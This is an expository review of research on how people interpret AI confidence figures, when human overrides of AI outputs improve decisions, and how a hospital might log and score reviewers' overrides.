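After the AI system had made five confident errors and given at least 25 ordinary answers, people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as the group that had seen no such errors, but they still bet less. This lost them money, because someone whose judgements are right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent she bets, and would earn most by betting the full 10 cents each time. The bets measure how much people trusted their own reading of the confidence figure, and this trust recovered more slowly than their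 ability to read the figure.

Some of this caution was reasonable. The participants did not know that the run of errors was over, and a system that has just been wrong five times in a row at high confidence may fail again. The caution is harder to justify after dozens of ordinary answers. However, the experiment took only about seven minutes, so it cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day.

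Confidence was also a clearer guide to whether the ordinary answers were right than it is in most real systems. Right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The figures separated right answers from wrong ones extremely well, but they were far too low above 55% and too high below 45%, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated. Before the five errors, no answer above 55% had been wrong. People who use a real system, where some confident answers are wrong from the start, might react less strongly.

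Confident errors on one subject also lowered bets on another. In a further test with 62 people, the researchers mixed mathematics and trivia questions and put confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants did distinguish between the subjects, but a reviewer who reacted the same way would check more of a system's good outputs because it had failed on a different kind of case.

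### Confidence that people infer from words and speed

People often aren't shown a confidence percentage. A chatbot usually gives its answer with an explanation, and the reader has to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' estimates with the probabilities that the models had calculated internally but not displayed.

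In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with ordinary explanations. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance, so most of the information in those probabilities did not reach the readers.

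Readers of the exam answers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had chosen questions to cover all levels of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models were right on only 50% to 55% of the exam questions. Readers used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better, which could explain part of the overestimate, but not their trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

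The second experiment, with 179 people, had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should, but also with the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the statements without an explanation about 9. Readers were no better at telling which answers were right when they saw long explanations. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

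Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. For these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most participants did not know the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. A reader who could check another source or ask an expert could do more with the same warning.

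In seven experiments, first released as *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming found that observers also used response speed to judge how confident a person or AI system was. Observers thought an AI system was more confident than a person who had behaved identically. This difference appeared in judgements about images and in general knowledge, and was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. Changing what observers believed about the system's ability also changed how confident they thought it was.

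A quick answer from a person often indicates certainty. A language model's speed also depends on the length of its answer, how busy the servers are and how much reasoning the user has asked for, so a reviewer who takes a quick reply as a confident one may be mistaken.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

An AI system's answer that conveys confidence without giving a figure may also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

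The researchers asked about details that seldom appear in writing and chose a language model that got them wrong almost every time. In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. From the third experiment on, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

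| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | 812 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | 843 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth | 853 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake in the last three experiments, people with access to the AI system answered about 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The wrong advice therefore replaced answers that some people would have got right. Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence in each answer. When no money was at stake, these ratings averaged 76 out of 100 for people with the AI system and 30 for those without it.

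People were more careful when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with the AI system rose from 11% to 16%. But they declined only 8% of the questions, so they were still wrong on about 76%. Because they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and would have lost nothing by declining all six.

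The experiment shows that a plausible wrong answer can lead people who would have said "I don't know" to answer wrongly with confidence, but it doesn't show that they were unreasonable to trust the system. Nobody warned them that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail, and most had probably used AI systems that answer simple factual questions well. Because a right answer gained as much as a wrong answer lost, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. A participant who thought the system was right 70% of the time would expect to gain 4 cents per question by following it, so answering was sensible given that belief, even though the belief was mistaken.

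The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, as it is in most systems that organisations choose to use. People with such a good source should say "I don't know" less often. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a web page, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The system also displayed no confidence figure. More people might have declined to answer if it had reported 20% confidence in its guess about the uniform, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

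The third experiment suggests that a small change to the form can also affect how often people decline to answer. Without AI, people declined only 17% of questions when they had no money at stake, about half as many as in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that participants were more inclined to guess because they had to rate their confidence after each question. If so, an organisation that asks reviewers for a confidence rating should make sure they can still decline to decide.

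### Is a calibrated figure the best one to show?

Li and colleagues found that calibrated confidence helped people most. But *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people sometimes did better when the advice looked more certain than it was.

Participants chose between two answers in each of four tasks: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person had a high income. They marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" advice was really the average response of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

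People changed their response to the advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when someone would respond to the advice and by how much, and used it to choose a new confidence figure for each answer. Their formula has the same form as Platt scaling, with two adjustable numbers, $w$ and $b$. They chose the values that their model predicted would give the best final answers from people, rather than fitting them to the system's past accuracy. If $w$ and $b$ are both 1, for example, an original confidence of 50% is shown as 73%, and 75% is shown as 89%.

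They then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated figures. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all tasks. With British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The groups were small, but the improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

A doctor who overrates her own judgement shows how this can work. Suppose she is right on 60% of a difficult group of X-rays but believes she is right on 85%. The program reports a calibrated 75%. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, she keeps her own answer because 85 is more than 75. If their errors are independent, the program is right in two-thirds of these disagreements:

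$$\frac{0.75\times 0.40}{0.75\times 0.40+0.60\times 0.25}=0.67.$$

If the program displayed 89% instead, she would switch to its answer and be right twice as often in these cases. But suppose the program is right only 55% of the time on another group of X-rays and still displays more than 85%. It would then be right in about 45% of disagreements, and switching would make her less accurate.

Exaggeration therefore helps when people give too little weight to advice that is clearly better than their own judgement. This may explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite with a similar task. Their system was right on 70% of city photographs and people working alone were right on 65%, so there was little to gain from following it more often. In the American test by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice on cities was right 87% of the time, while people in the earlier data had scored 71% before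 seeing any advice. In their simulations, the benefit also grew with the accuracy of the advice, from 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time to 3.1 points at 85%.

Vodrahalli's participants also got no feedback on individual answers, so they could not discover that the figures were too high. With feedback, they might have reacted like the people who saw confident errors in the betting game. Dhuliawala and colleagues make this point and see no contradiction between the two results, because the earlier experiment did not follow trust over time.

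The displayed figure can also cause mistakes if anyone uses it for another decision. For example, a hospital that sends patients home only when "no pneumonia" is at least 85% likely would wrongly discharge a patient whose 75% likelihood was displayed as 89%. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

### Confidence that fits what the user already knows

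Even when an AI system's confidence is calibrated, a perfectly rational person may be unable to make good use of it in a straightforward way, because she also has her own view of each case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

Suppose a program estimates each patient's chance of having pneumonia, and a doctor forms her own impression before seeing the estimate. Among patients with the same estimate, half look ill to her. The table shows how many actually have pneumonia.

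| Program's estimate | Patient looks well to the doctor | Patient looks ill to the doctor | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 45% | 95% | 70% |

Suppose a program's pneumonia estimates are perfectly calibrated, but among patients who look well to the doctor, those with higher estimates are less likely to be ill. This could happen if the program sometimes mistakes a harmless mark for pneumonia and the doctor recognises the mark. If she treats everyone with at least a 50% chance of pneumonia, she should treat the patients who look well at an estimate of 60% but not those at 70%. Hardly anyone would think of this rule, and a doctor who followed it would seem confused.

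Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez want the figure to be aligned with the user's confidence, so that for any given impression of the patient, a higher estimate never means a lower chance of pneumonia. They show that a developer can achieve this by calibrating the program separately at each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the program would ask for the doctor's impression first and then report 55%, 65%, 45% or 95%. She could use those figures directly, and they would all be accurate. The researchers' experiments on four decision tasks suggest that alignment may improve people's decisions.

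These findings are compatible with Vodrahalli's because they concern different problems. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume a rational user and ask whether the confidence figure gives her the information she needs. Vodrahalli and colleagues start with users who misjudge advice and adjust the figure to compensate. Raising the figure from 75% to 89% cannot help a doctor who would have used the true figure correctly, and a doctor who is too sure of herself may still misuse an aligned one.

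### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

The overconfident doctor misjudged her own accuracy, so a hospital could try to correct that and leave the program's confidence figure unchanged. If she learned that she is right on 60% of difficult X-rays, not 85%, she would follow the program at a calibrated confidence of 75%, with no need to exaggerate the figure.

In *"Are You Really Sure?"* (2024), Ma and colleagues compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers: asking them to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat the answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how their past confidence compared with their accuracy. Better-calibrated self-confidence improved the joint performance of people and the AI system, and made people's reliance on the system more rational in some respects but not all.

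A reviewer's average accuracy across all cases may still mislead them if they are good at some kinds of case and poor at others. In *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?* (2023), Ma and colleagues used each person's predicted performance on similar cases to estimate how likely that person was to be right on the current one. They used this estimate and the AI system's confidence to guide people's choices. People relied on the system more appropriately than when they saw only its confidence.

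A hospital using this method would need to know each doctor's accuracy on each kind of case, as it does for the cost rule. But here it must measure that accuracy from answers the doctors gave before they saw the program's.

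## Do human overrides improve the results?

A doctor's response to a confidence figure matters to a hospital mainly because it affects how many patients get the right treatment. To find out whether the doctor's review helps, the hospital has to compare the results of the system alone, the doctor alone, and the doctor reviewing the system's output on the same kind of case.

Many studies report how clinicians perform alone and with AI assistance, but not how the AI performs alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review that pooled 23 studies, clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI assistance. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared rose from 82% to 87%, although the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures suggest that AI assistance helped the clinicians, but they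 don't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI systems' own results, since the systems might have detected more or less than 79% of the cancers by themselves.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured all three results. They extracted 370 comparisons between a human-AI combination and whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments used different measures, so they converted each difference to Hedges' g:

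$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{combined}}-\bar{x}_{\text{better alone}}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an average score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores and $J$ a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Compared with people alone, it was +0.64. The AI systems therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better on average to pick the stronger of the two and let it work alone.

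Combinations of people and AI systems did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the system ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate ($g$ = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, so the losses came largely from bad overrides.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks.

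| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The change in accuracy from overrides is

$$\Delta=o\,(r-s),$$

where $o$ is the share of outputs that people override, $r$ the share of those overrides that are right, and $s$ the share of the overridden outputs that were right. Suppose people overrode the AI system on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews. To lower accuracy from 73% to 69%, they must have corrected 8 errors and spoiled 12 right answers. Twenty overrides chosen at random would have corrected only about 5 errors, so these people would have beaten chance and still lowered accuracy.

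Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. A simpler explanation may also be true. A weaker system makes more errors, so a reviewer with the same ability to spot them will correct more of them and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

Showing the AI system's confidence made no significant difference to these results. The meta-analysis recorded only whether a confidence figure was shown, so gains from informative figures may have cancelled losses from misleading ones. The finding therefore does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which people closely followed the displayed figure.

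Later evidence on newer systems is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, in *AutoAnalysis*, they also found a loss. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35).

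The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI system alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and the AI system did different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the reason.

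In most of these experiments, people worked on every case. An organisation that sends reviewers only selected outputs could do better than the averages, because reviewers can't introduce errors into easy cases they never see.

### People who overrode the AI well

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people each sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. An AI system helped them with 192 of the photographs. One group's system was less accurate than people, another's was about as accurate, and a third's was more accurate. The screen showed the system's probability for each category as a shade of green.

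People did better with each of the three systems than without them, and with the weakest system they also beat the system itself. The researchers compared people's accuracy with AI help to a theoretical limit, which counts an image as right if either the person or the AI system got it right. People came close to this limit, which they could reach only by always knowing whom to trust. With the two better systems, their accuracy was also fairly close to the system's own, so there seems to have been little left to gain from overrides.

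Tejeda Lemus and colleagues give three reasons for this success. People are expert at recognising everyday objects and have a good sense of when an image is too blurred to make out. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, which may have made them reconsider it. They also saw the correct answer after every image, so they could learn when the system was reliable. Every participant had all three advantages, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

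Some evidence supports the third reason. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis's 74 papers gave participants a chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 papers included feedback.

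| Conditions in the experiment | Hedges' g against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 0.12 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 |

Only the loss with explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn the outcome cannot find out which explanations to distrust. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and the last row contains only 24 comparisons. Feedback is also much easier to provide in an experiment than in a hospital, where a doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one.

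### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Skilled professionals do not always use an AI system's output well. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. For some cases the radiologists also saw the AI system's probability for each disease, for some the patient's clinical history, and for some both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI system had.

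The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying it. They moved their estimates towards its probabilities, but on average their diagnoses were no better. Their diagnoses did improve when they had the clinical history.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI system's probability too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A simple model of how they combined the two is

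$$\log(\text{final odds})=\log(\text{own odds})+b\,\log\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times as likely the AI system's output is if the patient has the disease as if she does not. The correct weight $b$ is 1, provided that the radiologist calculates $\lambda$ for patients who already look the same to her.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the AI system's output came from separate evidence, it would justify tripling those odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the system only responded to the same shadow, its output adds nothing, and 75% is still right. A radiologist who mistakes the output for separate evidence, but gives it half the weight such evidence would deserve, ends up at 84%. Giving it too little weight partly offsets the error of counting the shadow twice, so training her only to trust the system more would make this estimate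 worse. The same training would help if the system had found something she missed.

Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make AI assistance harmful but underweighting alone cannot, since a person who uses only some of a useful signal is still better off than one who has none. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI advice when it is a recommendation in words instead of a probability.

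AI assistance improved diagnoses when the system was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. This difference, which the average obscures, matters for review thresholds because a confidence threshold sends doctors the cases on which the system is uncertain. In this experiment, radiologists would have done better on many of those cases without seeing the system's probability. The best arrangement the researchers calculated assigned most cases either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who could see its output.

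These results depend on the standard of comparison. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. If the specialists tend to miss the same thing, a radiologist who correctly overrides the AI system could be scored as less accurate.

### Who gains from a more accurate adviser?

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, examined how the gain from working with AI depends on what people know about their own ability. They asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A random group of 493 saw an AI system's calibrated probability for half of the photographs. This group knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and they got no feedback.

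People were about 72% accurate on photographs where they had AI help, compared with 65.5% for the group without it. But the system alone was as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone, and 68% of those who had its help did worse than if they had copied all of its answers. The other 32% did at least as well as the system, although some of them were probably lucky.

The researchers measured each person's calibration as the gap between their average confidence and their share of right answers when they judged photographs without AI help. Almost 80% of people were overconfident, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI system, a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly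 10 points.

Overconfident people overrode the AI system too often, so they lost most on photographs where it was right, while underconfident people lost most where it was wrong. Calibration made no difference to the accuracy of people who never saw the AI system, so it does not seem to be just a measure of skill. Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect calibration would sharply reduce the differences in people's performance with AI, but they based this on a simulation and did not try to improve anyone's calibration.

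### What happens when a system defers

People who calculate the benefits of deferral usually assume that doctors will decide deferred cases as they would have without any AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient may have several of these conditions or none, so each case requires three treatment decisions.

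Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two versions of an AI system for six more patients. One version showed its predictions for all three diseases. The other withheld the predictions that were mostly wrong and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. Before starting, clinicians assigned to this second version had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

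The table covers only the 28 of 135 predictions that the second version withheld. The AI system was right on about 10% of those and on 91% of the others, or about 74% overall.

| Decisions on the 28 mostly wrong predictions | Clinician alone | Clinician sees the prediction | Clinician told that the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
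| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed 42% of the needed treatments when they knew that the AI system had deferred, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message didn't mean that. Or the diseases for which the system gave a prediction may have come to mind more easily.

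The comparison with clinicians working alone has a weakness: those cases always came first, so clinicians may have become tired or careless later. We would then expect more unneeded treatments too, but those stayed at about 40%. Still, the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. Clinicians missed about the same share of needed treatments with both versions of the AI system, a comparison that was properly randomised.

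Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Bondi and colleagues (2022), who found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions in a wildlife-conservation task. In that task, the system withheld either all of its output or none, so when it deferred, no other prediction remained on the screen to draw people's attention.

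The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system couldn't do that, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. Even so, a hospital may be using the wrong reviewer error rate in its cost rule if that rate comes from doctors working without AI. It needs the error rate on deferred cases, measured when doctors can see the deferral message.

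### The outcomes nobody sees

Experiments can score overrides against known answers, but they can't show whether people override more wisely in their real jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner.

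A firm can see how long the yellow applicant stayed, but not how long the rejected green one would have stayed. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone observes. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed it by looking at green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. These green applicants stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though applicants who were never hired may have been different.

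The problem is more serious in bail decisions, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge detains a defendant whom a risk tool recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have missed his hearing, but if she releases one against the tool's advice, everyone can see whether he does. A court that counts only visible failures will therefore blame judges for lenient overrides and never for harsh ones.

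Analysts can't solve this by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. The judge may have detained a man because he threatened to flee, which was not in the tool's data. But if a court assigns cases to judges at random, analysts can compare the judges' results. Suppose one judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 12 miss their hearings. Another releases 90, and 18 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 10 extra defendants account for 6 of the missed hearings. If the tool gave each of those 10 a 20% risk, it would have predicted only 2 missed hearings, so the strict judge was detecting a risk that the tool had missed. If only 1 of the 10 had missed his hearing, her overrides would have kept people in jail without detecting any additional risk.

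In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used a more elaborate method based on the same idea. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. The calculation assumes that judges differ mainly in strictness. If the lenient judge detains some defendants whom the strict one would release, the 10 extra releases no longer correspond to a specific group of defendants.

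Medicine has the same difficulty, because doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI system in practice to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the system was right or stopped checking it carefully, and the number of disagreements alone can't show which.

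### What makes an override useful?

The best overrides in these studies used information the system lacked. Agarwal's radiologists made better diagnoses when they could read the clinical history. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the judges who beat the algorithm made more use of relevant private information, while the others overreacted to striking events. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and the planners who made large changes to sales forecasts probably also used information their systems lacked.

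A reviewer's private information does not improve the results if she combines it badly with the system's output. The radiologists had useful information of their own and still gained nothing from the AI system. Looking again at the same evidence helps only if the reviewer reads it better than the system does, as people did with the birds. Her own certainty is a poor guide to whether she does, since most people in Caplin's experiment overrated themselves.

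Defenders of discretion can reply that all these comparisons judge reviewers by one measured aim. A hiring test that predicts how long people stay is little help in predicting whether they treat customers well. A judge may release a mother because nobody else can look after her children, even though she is likely to miss a hearing. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a version of this point by limiting their conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers measured.

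Overrides can reduce total harm even when most of them replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a doctor counts an unnecessary course of antibiotics as 1 unit of harm and a missed pneumonia as 10. The program reports "no pneumonia" with a well-calibrated 85% confidence for 100 patients, and she treats them all. She has overridden 85 right answers to correct 15 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 85% to 15%, but total harm falls from 150 units to 85. In general, she should treat whenever the odds of disease exceed the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the harm of a missed case, which is 1/10 here.

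Other aims do not excuse every override, though. If managers were accepting shorter service in return for better workers, the people they hired as exceptions should have been more productive, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of that. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who outperformed the algorithm did so on fairness as well as accuracy. A good reason for an override applies in every courtroom, but two judges with different priorities will treat the same mother differently.

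If a court agrees that parents who care for children alone should have a better chance of release, it can ask every defendant about children and include the answer in its recommendation. If a hospital agrees that a missed pneumonia is ten times as harmful, it can lower the probability at which the program recommends treatment. The doctor would then have no reason to override the program for those 100 patients, but she would still have one for a patient allergic to the antibiotic.

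## How should a review process be set up and tested?

To find out which of a doctor's overrides help, a hospital needs to record more than her decisions. It can ask her to estimate the chance of pneumonia before she sees the program's answer, then separately record her estimate, the program's figure and her reason for any change. Once it learns the diagnosis, it can score both figures and use the scores to decide where to set the review threshold and how freely she should depart from the program.

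### An estimate before the program's answer

The doctor's first estimate shows how she would have done alone, so the hospital can compare her, the program, and the two together without running a separate experiment.

The first estimate should also make her less dependent on the program, but the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the tool's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

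In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice, one of which asked people for their own answer first. In their experiment with 199 people, the designs, taken together, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

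There is therefore a stronger case for using a first estimate to measure the doctor's contribution than to improve it. She may also put less effort into the estimate if she knows the program's answer will follow. The hospital can test this by hiding the program's answer altogether on a few cases and comparing her accuracy. The form should still let her record that she can't tell.

### What to store

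The table shows a log entry for one X-ray.

| Item in the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program's answer, confidence and version | No pneumonia, 90%, version 3.2 |
| Why the doctor saw the case | Confidence below the 93% threshold |
| Her chance of pneumonia before seeing the answer | 40% |
| Her chance of pneumonia afterwards | 25% |
| Decision | Treat for pneumonia |
| Reason for overriding the program | Recent intensive care, unknown to the program |
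| Time spent | 4 minutes |
| Confirmed diagnosis and its source | Pneumonia, CT scan |

The program gave pneumonia a 10% chance, so its Brier score on this patient is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The doctor's first estimate scores 0.36 and her second 0.56. Lower is better, so her second estimate was better than the program's but worse than her first. One patient proves little, but if the same thing happens over several hundred, the program's figure is making her estimates worse. The hospital can discover this only if it keeps her first estimate as well as her second.

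The reviewer should record her reason for an override before anyone knows the diagnosis, since it is easy to find a good reason afterwards. A short list of reasons makes the entries easy to count, and a line of free text covers cases the list doesn't fit. Without recorded reasons, the hospital can measure how well her overrides do on average but can't tell which kinds to encourage.

### Two hundred reversals

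Suppose the doctor reviews 1,000 outputs of "no pneumonia", of which 850 are right. She reverses 200 of the 1,000, and later tests show that 80 of those 200 patients had pneumonia. She has corrected 80 errors and changed 120 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 85% to 81%.

A correct reversal saves 1,000 because the patient gets treatment in time. A wrong one costs 300 for unnecessary treatment and a night in hospital. The total gain is

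$$80\times 1{,}000-120\times 300=44{,}000.$$

To calculate this, the hospital needs the program's original answer, the doctor's decision, the confirmed diagnosis and a value for each kind of error. It will conclude that the doctor's reversals did harm if it looks only at accuracy, and it will credit her with 80,000 if it counts only the errors she caught.

At these values, reversals break even when about 23% of them are right (300 / 1,300). The doctor was right in 40% of hers, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The result depends more on the 1,000 saved by each correct reversal. If that figure were below 450, the same reversals would lose money. The hospital should therefore settle these values before it sees the outcomes, because otherwise someone could choose values that justify any set of overrides.

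It also has to include the 800 reviews that changed nothing. At 20 per review, the 1,000 reviews cost 20,000, which reduces the gain to 24,000.

The program's confidence helps show whether the doctor added anything. If its average confidence on the 200 reversed outputs was 60%, a calibrated program would be wrong on about 80 of them, so the hospital could have had the same gain by treating these patients without asking her. If the average was 90%, a calibrated program would be wrong on only about 20. Finding 80 errors would then suggest that she used information the program lacked, unless the program is overconfident about that kind of patient.

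The recorded reasons can show where the gain came from.

| Reason for reversal | Reversals | Right | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from the patient's history | 60 | 45 | +40,500 |
| Faulty or unusual image | 40 | 20 | +14,000 |
| Different reading of the same image | 100 | 15 | −10,500 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | +44,000 |

Without the last group, the gain would have been 54,500. But the hospital shouldn't ban such reversals yet. Of the 100 reversals, 15 were right, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, and the top of that range is just above the break-even point.

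### How the Bank of England scores its forecasts

*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bank of England does this kind of scoring. Bank staff compare the published forecasts with those from several statistical and economic models, including a "hands-free" run of the Bank's main model with no human adjustments. They give each model only the data available to the forecasters at the time. A hospital should follow the same rule and not blame a doctor for overlooking a test result that arrived the next day.

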